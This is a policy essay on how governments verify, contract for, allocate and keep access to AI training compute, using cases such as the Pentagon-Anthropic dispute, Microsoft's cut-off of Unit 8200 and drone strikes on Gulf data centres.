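If an owner hid 12,900 chips in a cluster of 100,000, an auditor who checked 22 chips would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the hidden ones. This assumes that each check is reliable and that the owner can't predict which chips the auditor will pick.

An auditor can check what the chips computed by repeating part of the work. The developer hands over its code, data and saved checkpoints, and the auditor reruns a random stretch of the training to see whether it leads from one checkpoint to the next. The results rarely match exactly, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so the auditor has to tell harmless differences from cheating.

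Recent work has made good progress on verifying inference. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) reports that 300 tokens of output are enough to detect that a model has been secretly compressed to 4-bit numbers, with an AUC above 0.999. AUC is the chance that a test rates a random dishonest sample as more suspicious than a random honest one. This would help a ministry check that a supplier is running the model the ministry paid for, but it wouldn't reveal a training run on machines the supplier hadn't declared.

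Technical verification of training is further behind. Baker and colleagues' 2025 study, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, found that states could eventually verify agreements by combining features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes, but that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them. For now, a government should treat technical verification as a supplement to inspectors, logs and people willing to report violations.

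### Contract terms or a general law

A government can get much of this faster by contract than by law. A contract can require the supplier to identify everyone with an account on the cluster, keep job logs for two years, admit inspectors at a day's notice and report any use by others of chips reserved for the government. The government can make these terms as strict as its work requires and withhold payment if the supplier breaks them. A contract can also cover machines abroad, where the government's laws may not apply.

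Contract terms are particularly useful for checking the supplier. They can let the government run its own test job at random times, compare the speed with the acceptance test, and count the accelerators that respond. If the supplier has quietly lent idle accelerators to another customer, some will be missing or slow.

They are much less useful for watching other customers. The US Stored Communications Act generally bars a cloud company that serves the public from giving a government agency records about a customer unless the customer consents or the agency uses legal process. The supplier could make consent a term of service for everyone on a shared cluster, but some customers would leave, so it is often simpler for the government to rent the whole cluster.

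A law covers suppliers that have no government contract, and a developer with something to hide would choose one of those. It can also impose penalties much larger than the loss of a contract fee. But a law takes years to pass and has to suit every company it covers. The 2023 reporting rules came from an executive order, which was faster than passing a law, but the next president quickly revoked them. A sensible government would use contracts for the machines it depends on and legislation for large training runs elsewhere.

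### Who gets national capacity

Officials also have to choose among the government's own users. A cluster of 12,900 chips running constantly supplies about 113 million chip-hours a year. One training run of 10^26 operations uses a quarter of that, as much as 280 research projects of 100,000 chip-hours each. An official who approves the run is therefore turning those projects away, perhaps without reading their applications.

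Scientific computing has the most developed procedure for allocating computer time. INCITE, the US Department of Energy programme that allocates most of the time on the department's largest supercomputers, asks outside scientists to rank proposals by merit, and technical staff check that each project's software can use the machine well. This works for research that other scientists can read, but badly for secret projects and for companies that don't want competitors' advisers to see their plans. Annual rounds are also slow for AI.

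Ministers can instead reserve capacity for a named body, as the UK does for its AI Security Institute, and let that body decide how to use it. Reservations are quick and predictable, but hours can sit idle while other users queue. A government could reduce the waste by releasing unused hours each week. Emergencies need a different decision-maker. The 2021 US blueprint for a standby reserve gave a separate oversight body the power to activate it, so that the office running the reserve couldn't do so alone.

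Rejected applicants can usually do little more than ask for comments and apply again. In the United States, a company that loses a federal contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, but a grant of machine time normally isn't a procurement contract, so rejected applicants normally can't use this route. A full appeal on scientific merit would take too long. An appeal limited to conflicts of interest and errors of fact could finish in two weeks, and reserving 5 percent of the cluster would provide over 5 million chip-hours a year for applicants who win their appeals.

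The US government's handling of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows the risk of allocating access without published rules. After placing export controls on the model, the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use it again. According to GovConWire, the department did not specify how many organisations would get access or how it chose them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the department's letter put the approved names in an annex. An organisation left off the list had no published criteria to meet. The controls lasted less than three weeks, so the harm was probably small, but a national cluster run this way for years would favour applicants who knew the right officials.

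### Suppliers that compete with their users

Many of the companies that can supply a large cluster also train models, including Google, Amazon, SpaceX, SoftBank and South Korea's Naver. Such a supplier can estimate the size of a rival's next model from the measurements described above. When machines are scarce, it can also put its own researchers first, or give a competitor the worst part of the network and blame a fault. No good public evidence shows that a cloud company has done this to a government-backed developer, but a tenant would find it hard to prove.

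A similar problem arose in online retail, where the European Commission was concerned that Amazon used confidential data from independent sellers to guide its own competing retail business. In 2022 Amazon made binding commitments to stop using the data that way. A compute contract could similarly bar the supplier's model developers from seeing tenants' usage records and let an outside auditor inspect the access logs. If the contract also set an order of priority for shortages, the auditor could check the supplier's decisions against it.

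Completely separating cloud providers from AI developers would be a stronger measure. EU law requires electricity transmission operators to be largely independent of companies that generate power. A similar rule for compute would stop Google from selling cloud capacity and training Gemini on the same machines, and it would break up the companies with the most experience running frontier-scale clusters. Few governments have enough alternative suppliers to attempt this.

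The public side has conflicts of interest too. Professors on an allocation panel may have colleagues among the applicants, and a public fund that invests in start-ups has a financial reason to give them chips. Panel members can sit out decisions that involve their colleagues. But when all the applicants are the fund's own investments or their competitors, the fund has a stake in every decision, so a different body should decide those cases.

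### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Some suppliers also want a say in what the government does with their product. The best-documented case concerns AI models. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

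That autumn, the department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Defense Department and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, and in March the department designated it a supply chain risk under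 two laws.

The government's main argument is that officials, acting within the law, should decide how the armed forces use their tools. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during an operation. In May the government's lawyer told an appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

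Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control lethal weapons, and that existing surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer argued that the department could have stopped buying from the company, a less intrusive measure that Congress requires agencies to consider first.

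Much of the dispute depends on what a supplier can do after delivery. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model that the department has deployed. Its limits on military use are purely contractual. Michael's fear of a mid-operation shutdown therefore has little support. But Anthropic trains the next version, and could in principle build refusals into it. The department and its cloud providers test each version before they use it, which should catch an obvious refusal but might miss one that appears only in rare situations.

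Courts applying different laws have disagreed. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it due process. She struck down one designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but wrote that the department was free to choose its supplier. She thought the government had undercut its case by threatening to use the Defense Production Act, which treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

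On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). It also rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

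On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

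The government has acted inconsistently. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, kept using Mythos. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relays a report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. The NSA's use reportedly excludes Americans' data, which would keep it within the surveillance limit, but outsiders can't confirm this. Embedded engineers might see more than Anthropic can from its own offices.

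Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June because of White House limits (DiMolfetta 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The government lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models at the end of that month, after the company added safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). By September, the Defense Department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

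The government has a good case for refusing to buy a model whose limits it doesn't accept. Its case for also barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic is much weaker, because such a ban doesn't make a military system safer.

### What carries over to compute

The Pentagon feared a shutdown by Anthropic, but a shutdown by a cloud operator is far more realistic. An operator that decides a training run breaks its acceptable use policy can stop the run in minutes. A government therefore has more reason to seek an "any lawful use" clause for rented machines than for a model already running on its own systems.

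The operator also has a weaker case for refusing. Anthropic based its objection to autonomous weapons partly on what it knew about Claude's failures. A company that rents out chips doesn't know how the customer's model behaves and usually can't tell what the model is for. It may still object on moral grounds or worry about its reputation and staff. It could state those objections before signing, when the government can still go elsewhere, and agree to continue service for a fixed period if a dispute arises later. Six months, the phase-out period in the Anthropic case, would be enough to finish a 90-day run and move the results.

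Hegseth's order to contractors could have affected Anthropic's access to compute, because Amazon and Google both sell to the military and rent machines to Anthropic. As written, the order would have made them choose between their defence contracts and one of their largest AI customers. A government that buys a lot of cloud capacity can therefore threaten a developer's access to compute without owning any machines or passing a law. Lin found that the supply chain statute gave Hegseth no power to issue the order.

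### What auditors and the public can check

The public knows more about private compute contracts than about most government ones. The prices SpaceX charges Anthropic and Google are public because companies that sell shares must disclose important contracts. CoreWeave had to file its agreements with OpenAI and Meta for the same reason. The Army's share of capacity at Fort Bliss and the government's share of the cost of Lux are not public, and classified budgets hide most of what the intelligence agencies spend.

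It is harder to find out how compute is used than what it costs. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director described the agency's part in a voluntary programme for testing AI models but didn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Legislators on the intelligence committees can ask in private, but they depend largely on what the agencies tell them, and few have staff who could check a claim about a training run.

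Auditors have had trouble getting a full account of even unclassified AI work. In 2023 the GAO reviewed the lists of AI uses that civilian agencies must compile and found incomplete or inaccurate entries at 15 of the 20 agencies that had reported any uses. The Defense Department was exempt from the review. Federal contracts commonly let the GAO examine a supplier's records, so it could compare invoices with chip-hours delivered, but it would need the agency's cooperation to learn what the chips were used to produce.

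In the Anthropic case, lawsuits have revealed more than routine oversight did, including the negotiating emails, the technical limits on Anthropic's control and the four-page memorandum that contained the government's whole justification. Lin found nothing in the record about which less intrusive measures the department had considered. But such disclosure depends on a supplier being willing to sue a major customer, and most would rather keep the business.

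Governments could publish more at little risk. An annual table of chip-hours bought, delivered and left idle, by agency and broad purpose, would let the public judge whether the capacity was worth its price. A foreign intelligence service would learn little from yearly totals that it couldn't estimate from the size of the buildings and their power lines. Secret programmes could report the same figures to a legislative committee, and an inspector with the right clearances could check them against the operator's meters.

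## How access fails: withdrawal, foreign law, attack and shortage

A government can lose access to compute even if an audit confirms that its supplier delivered every chip-hour it sold last year. The supplier may withdraw, go bankrupt or have to obey another state's law. A drone attack or a software fault may stop the machines, or too many customers may want them at once. Most of the documented cases involve ordinary cloud services rather than training runs, so their effect on training has to be inferred.

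### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On September 25, 2025, Microsoft cut off some services, including cloud storage and AI, to Unit 8200, a signals intelligence unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported on August 6 that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled the subscriptions because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

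Microsoft made the decision without reading the unit's data. According to Smith, the reviewers used the company's financial statements, internal documents and messages, and found evidence that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands. Encryption therefore gives a government little protection against this kind of cut-off, because a provider can act on billing records and a newspaper report.

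The cut-off seems to have done little harm. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites Israeli press reports in which military officials said the unit had expected the move and backed up its data first, though the officials had reason to play down any damage. CBS News relayed a Guardian report that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, but neither Amazon nor the Israeli military confirmed it. Smith gave no date for restoring the services.

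The unit had 50 days between the article and the cut-off. By July, according to Berger, Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. Copying it all in that time would take a constant connection of about 21 gigabits per second, which a military agency can arrange. A training programme would have much less to copy because a full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model is only about 14 terabytes, but it would also need a new cluster. If a supplier stopped the example run of 10^26 operations halfway through, the government would still need 14 million chip-hours elsewhere to finish it.

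A supplier can also withdraw before it delivers anything. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford HAI brief by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), notes that OpenAI shelved its Stargate UK data centre project on its own initiative. A government that had planned its computing around that project would have had no machines to use and nothing to back up.

### The CLOUD Act and the French Senate

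Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant or other legal process can require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is. In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without French approval. Carniaux said under oath that he could not, but added that it had never happened.

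In this kind of failure, the government keeps its computing capacity but may lose the secrecy of its work, and a court can forbid the provider to tell the government when this happens. The risk lasts as long as the provider controls the data. The testimony concerned personal data, but training data and model weights on an American company's servers are also under its control.

Microsoft and AWS have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues read such promises as an admission that these services remain exposed to US jurisdiction. This reading is probably right, since the companies wouldn't need to go to court if they could ignore the order.

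Cloud companies sell three kinds of protection. The first lets the customer keep its encryption keys outside the provider's cloud, which works well for stored files but less well for training, because the chips have to decrypt the data. The second is a cloud that a local company runs with American technology, as S3NS does in France with Google's. AWS's European Sovereign Cloud has staff who live in the EU, but AWS owns it through German subsidiaries, so Meinhardt and colleagues consider its legal protection narrower. The third and strongest is a cloud with no connection to the provider's global network, although Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how isolated some of these systems are.

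Foreign law can also stop a service. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because the EU had sanctioned the refiner. Microsoft restored them about a week later, after Nayara sued. A government therefore needs to know every jurisdiction its supplier answers to, as well as the one where the machines are.

### The US rule on remote access to chips

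Chinese companies have got around US export controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. The US Commerce Department's export control bureau says a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

Under the rule, suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips for a data centre if they know the data centre will give "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million points of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. At 35 percent utilisation, that many chips would take 12 years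 to complete the example run. The rule counts the combined computing power of linked data centres, so dividing the work among them doesn't avoid the threshold.

Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Guidance that BIS (2026) issued in May did not require legitimate data centre operators to stop existing services. Service under a three-year lease could therefore go from tolerated to prohibited in less than nine months.

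The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Licences could soften the effect. A source in the same report said the rule could push Z.ai's next flagship model into 2027. Z.ai was already late, partly because American companies had made it harder for others to train on their models' answers.

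Other customers may benefit. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. It also cites an index that put the rental price of a B300 at $7.19 an hour in late November, down 7 percent from the end of October, though part of that fall may have come before the rule.

The rule also affects governments that have no dispute with the United States. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. A Malaysian ministry may now find it easier to rent from an American cloud company than from a local one that is waiting for a licence, but doing so would make the ministry more dependent on US law.

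### The strikes on Gulf data centres

In early March 2026, days after the US-Israeli war on Iran began, Iranian strikes damaged three AWS data centres. Amazon confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged its infrastructure (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Kahn (2026) reported that the resulting outages affected banking and payments.

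Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, which are separate data centres meant to back each other up. The strikes disabled two of the UAE's three zones at the same time, so standard recovery plans failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Fortune (2026) reported that the disruption was limited and local, whereas some of AWS's earlier software failures had spread around the world.

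The outage lasted months, however. Iran hit the sites several times, according to Tom's Hardware. At the end of April, AWS said neither its UAE region nor its Bahrain region could reliably support customers, and it had suspended billing (Tech Newsday, *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*, 2026). On September 15 it announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had restarted in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach.

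No published account mentions a large training run at these sites. A run there would have been harder to move elsewhere than a bank's website, because training needs thousands of available chips on one network. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the US military. A government that rents from a supplier to another country's armed forces may therefore share that supplier's risk of attack, even if the government is neutral.

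### Software faults and bankrupt suppliers

On October 20, 2025, a fault in the system that manages network addresses for an AWS database service disrupted AWS's northern Virginia region for about 15 hours. The outage affected banks, games and Britain's tax authority. Machines already running kept working, but customers had trouble starting new ones for about 14 hours.

A training run would probably have survived the first few hours. At the failure rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3, a run on 12,900 chips would have an unexpected interruption about every four hours. A team with spare machines already running could have continued, while one that had to start a replacement might have waited until the afternoon. Losing half a day would be a small setback in a 90-day run.

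A supplier's administrative mistake can also cut off access. In May 2024, Google Cloud accidentally deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, along with the duplicate that UniSuper kept with Google for protection. Members lost online access for about a week, and UniSuper recovered partly by using backups held at another company.

Bankruptcy is a greater risk with specialised chip-rental firms than with Amazon or Google. The specialised firms borrow heavily to buy chips that quickly lose value, and many depend on a few customers. Microsoft accounted for 62 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, for example. If rents fall or a large customer leaves, the remaining income may not cover the loans, which are often secured against the chips.

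A bankrupt firm can keep its machines running. Core Scientific, an American bitcoin miner that also hosted other companies' machines, kept operating through 13 months of bankruptcy. UKCloud, which served many British public bodies, went into liquidation in October 2022, and the liquidator kept its services running while customers arranged to move. But a small national laboratory may not get the same help as a supplier's largest customers.

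US bankruptcy law also lets a firm reject contracts that lose it money, and a government contract with a low fixed price is an obvious candidate for rejection. A government that had to replace 2,304 chips rented at $4.30 an hour each with others at the index price of $7.19 would pay about $58 million more a year. It could also lose most of any prepayment, because it would usually have to claim the money as an unsecured creditor, alongside others.

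### Shortage

Unlike the other failures, a shortage can occur when the supplier is solvent, willing and undamaged. The supplier has promised the same spare machines to several customers, assuming they won't all need them at once. This works in normal times, as it does for banks, but fails in a general emergency.

Suppose ten governments each pay for the right to call up 4,000 chips, and the provider keeps 12,000 available, enough for three governments. If each government needs its chips 5 percent of the time, for unrelated reasons, four or more will call at once only about 0.1 percent of the time. If a war or pandemic also makes all ten call together 1 percent of the time, the provider will still be short only about 1.1 percent of the time. But each government needs its chips only about 6 percent of the time, so the general emergency accounts for one in six of its hours of need. In those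 hours, equal shares would give it 1,200 chips instead of 4,000.

Real shortages have been milder than this. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions to its Kimi K3 model because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). In March 2020, when lockdowns increased demand for cloud services, Microsoft restricted some offers and gave priority to emergency services, healthcare and critical government systems. That policy helped governments, but it probably wouldn't have covered a ministry training a language model.

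A government can avoid this risk by contracting for dedicated capacity, or reduce it by asking how many other customers hold rights to the same machines and capping that number in the contract.

### Why a second site helps less than it seems

Suppose a government has two sites, each down 1 percent of the time for its own reasons. Both are down together 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or 0.01 percent. That is about 53 minutes a year. Now suppose a common cause, a single event that disables both, is present 0.5 percent of the time. With n sites, each down a fraction p of the time for its own reasons, and a common cause present a fraction c of the time, all of them are down

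c + (1 − c) × p^n

of the time. For two sites this is about 0.51 percent, or 45 hours a year, some fifty times more than before.

| Sites | Time with no site working, independent failures only | With a common cause 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1.5% |
| Two | 0.01% | 0.51% |
| Three | 0.0001% | 0.50% |

Once a government has two sites, adding a third hardly reduces the risk of losing access to all of them at once. Halving the risk from causes that would disable every site would cut the total risk nearly in half. A government with money for a third site should therefore first look for causes of failure that its existing two share.

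The average also doesn't show how long each failure lasts. A common cause that disables both sites for 45 hours every year and one that disables them for six months once a century both amount to being down about 0.5 percent of the time. A training team can easily wait out 45 hours, but a six-month outage, which is closer to what happened in the Gulf, could end the project.

Nobody has good data on c for training clusters. Reliability engineers often assume that a fixed fraction of each site's failures hits both sites at once. Even if only a tenth of each site's 1 percent downtime were shared in this way, both sites would be down together about 0.11 percent of the time, eleven times the figure for independent failures.

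| What the sites share | How both can fail | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Software fault, closed account, bankruptcy | A second company with its own systems |
| Chip maker | Faulty firmware, lack of parts, end of support | A second kind of accelerator and software that runs on both |
| Grid | Blackout or rationing | Sites on different grids, or generators with enough fuel |
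| Jurisdiction | Export control, court order, seizure | Suppliers and chips that no single state controls |

A government that spreads its compute across several sites can fairly easily use different operators. Sites hundreds of kilometres apart can still lose power together, as most of Spain and Portugal did for hours in April 2025. A shared jurisdiction is by far the hardest to avoid. Even if a government used Google's chips in Finland and Nvidia's in Japan, with different operators, US export controls would still apply to both.

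### Remedies and their limits

A second supplier protects well against a dispute, a bankruptcy or an operator's mistake, but splitting the chips between suppliers slows training even if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a government that could rent 12,900 chips in one cluster instead rents 10,300 from one supplier and 2,600 from another. The example run now takes 113 days on the larger cluster instead of 90 days on all 12,900 chips. If the main supplier fails halfway through the run, finishing on the other 2,600 chips takes another 223 days. The second contract keeps the project going, but the government would still want to find a bigger cluster quickly.

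Code that runs on several kinds of chips makes it easier to move training to another supplier, but that supplier still needs a suitable site. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) rates training as the least portable kind of AI work, partly because few sites have the necessary power, cooling and network. Portable code can also become outdated without anyone noticing, so the team should regularly move a small job to the other supplier and check that it gives the same results.

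Keeping copies of the weights and checkpoints is the cheapest remedy and probably the best value. The UniSuper and Gulf cases both show that a customer needs a copy outside the operator or region that might fail. But the government can't use a checkpoint to resume training until it finds another cluster.

Spare parts help a government that owns machines or hosts them on its territory. If 5 percent of the chips in a 12,900-chip cluster failed permanently each year, a two-year supply of spares would be 1,290 chips. These would help during an embargo but not with a software problem. Step-in rights are useful when a supplier goes bankrupt or abandons the site. They don't help if the building has been bombed, and a foreign supplier's own government may forbid the supplier to hand over the passwords.

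### Control and ownership

Cruzes separates legal sovereignty, which comes from jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, which is the practical ability to see what a system is doing, make decisions and carry them out. Cruzes works for Ciena, which sells network equipment, and emphasizes monitoring and automation, but the distinction is useful because a government can have either kind of sovereignty without the other.

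South Korea owns the accelerators it placed with three cloud companies, but the companies run them. If a company stopped the government's jobs, ownership would help the government recover the chips, but it would need another data centre to put them in. A customer that rents bare-metal machines, by contrast, controls the software and can spot a problem immediately, but the provider can still cut the power.

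A government that owns and operates its machines no longer has to worry about a cloud company's terms of use or finances, or about other customers being served first, but it still depends on the chip designer. US export controls on Nvidia chips badly delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, as Meinhardt and colleagues note. Even after installation, a government needs replacement parts, drivers and security updates from foreign companies. An embargo would gradually make the machines less reliable and less secure, though it wouldn't stop them at once.

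Ownership can even increase some risks. A government that spends its whole budget on one national data centre depends on a single site and a single grid, whereas a cloud customer with good backups can restart elsewhere. The AWS customers who recovered after the Gulf strikes were able to because they could run their workloads in other locations.

### The case for managed interdependence

Meinhardt and colleagues surveyed what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS, OpenAI and smaller companies sell as sovereign AI. They found that these products give governments more control over data and machines but usually change how governments depend on foreign suppliers without ending that dependence. Even companies that present themselves as national alternatives rely on foreign chips, clouds or models.

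They conclude that full self-sufficiency is practically impossible and that the task is "calibrating interdependence". They recommend that a government build domestic capacity where it is critical, use foreign suppliers where that is efficient, and prefer deals that leave it more choices and preserve its access to the best technology. They particularly recommend open models, which a government can run and adapt without the developer's permission.

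This advice is sensible against several of the failures above. Unit 8200 reportedly had its data backed up and UniSuper had a second supplier, and neither needed to make its own chips. A fully domestic cloud in the UAE would have been just as vulnerable to drones, and its customers might have had fewer places to move to.

The main argument against relying on interdependence is that it is rarely equal. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in 2019 that a state that controls the hubs of a global network can use them to spy on other states or cut them off. The CLOUD Act could be used for spying, and the remote-access rule is a means of cutting states off. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14 percent of its revenue. Governments as a group therefore matter to Nvidia, but one small state matters little to the company and even less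 to the US officials who write export rules.

Some states have leverage of their own. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and South Korea makes much of the memory that accelerators need. Both can threaten to retaliate against a cut-off, or at least make it harmful to the country that imposes it. The advice to negotiate dependencies suits them much better than it suits a country that only buys.

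Meinhardt and colleagues accept that the American companies' most viable rivals are also American, which weakens the authors' case for diversification. They give no method for deciding how much dependence is too much. Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the four authors consults for Google. The brief criticises all these companies, so it doesn't read like advocacy for them, but its advice to keep buying from abroad suits them.

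Managed interdependence is still the only realistic policy for most states, because they can't make frontier chips. But they need a minimum of computing capacity that would keep working if every foreign supplier left. A tenth of the example cluster, 1,290 chips, would cost about $49 million a year at Axe Compute's three-year price. It would take 900 days to complete the example training run, so it couldn't replace a frontier cluster. It could, however, run more than a thousand copies of a 70-billion-parameter model, enough to keep essential services working while the government looked for alternatives. The government should own and operate this minimum itself, since suppliers could withdraw rented capacity along with the rest.

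### How each arrangement fails

The table covers each arrangement in its usual form. US export controls can affect future supplies in every row because the machines are assumed to use American chips.

| Arrangement | Supplier withdraws | Foreign law | Attack or outage | Bankruptcy | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Little risk if the government runs the machines | Can block parts, updates and new chips | Serious if there is one site | Little risk | Existing machines safe, expansion at risk |
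| Dedicated capacity | High risk, limited by the notice period | Applies through the supplier | Serious, since the contract names the machines | High risk, including prepayments | Well protected |
| Reserved access | High risk | Applies through the supplier | Provider may have other machines | High risk | Depends on how many rights the provider has sold |
| Lease of public land | Developer may leave or stop replacing chips | Low risk with domestic companies | Serious if there is one site | State keeps the land but may lose the machines | High risk unless the state's share has priority |
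| Co-funded or pooled machine | Partner or host may withhold access | Host's law applies | Serious if there is one site | Low risk if public bodies own it | Fixed shares protect, turns may mean waiting |
| Subsidised private supplier | Supplier may prefer customers who pay more | Depends on the supplier's nationality | Less serious with many suppliers | Less serious with many suppliers | High risk |
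| Standby reserve | Provider may refuse or delay | Can block a foreign provider | Less serious with several regions | Agreement may end with the provider | High risk if others can call on the same machines |
| Legal priority | Strong protection within the state's jurisdiction | Another state can forbid compliance | No protection | Can't keep a bankrupt supplier running | State goes first, but capacity doesn't grow |
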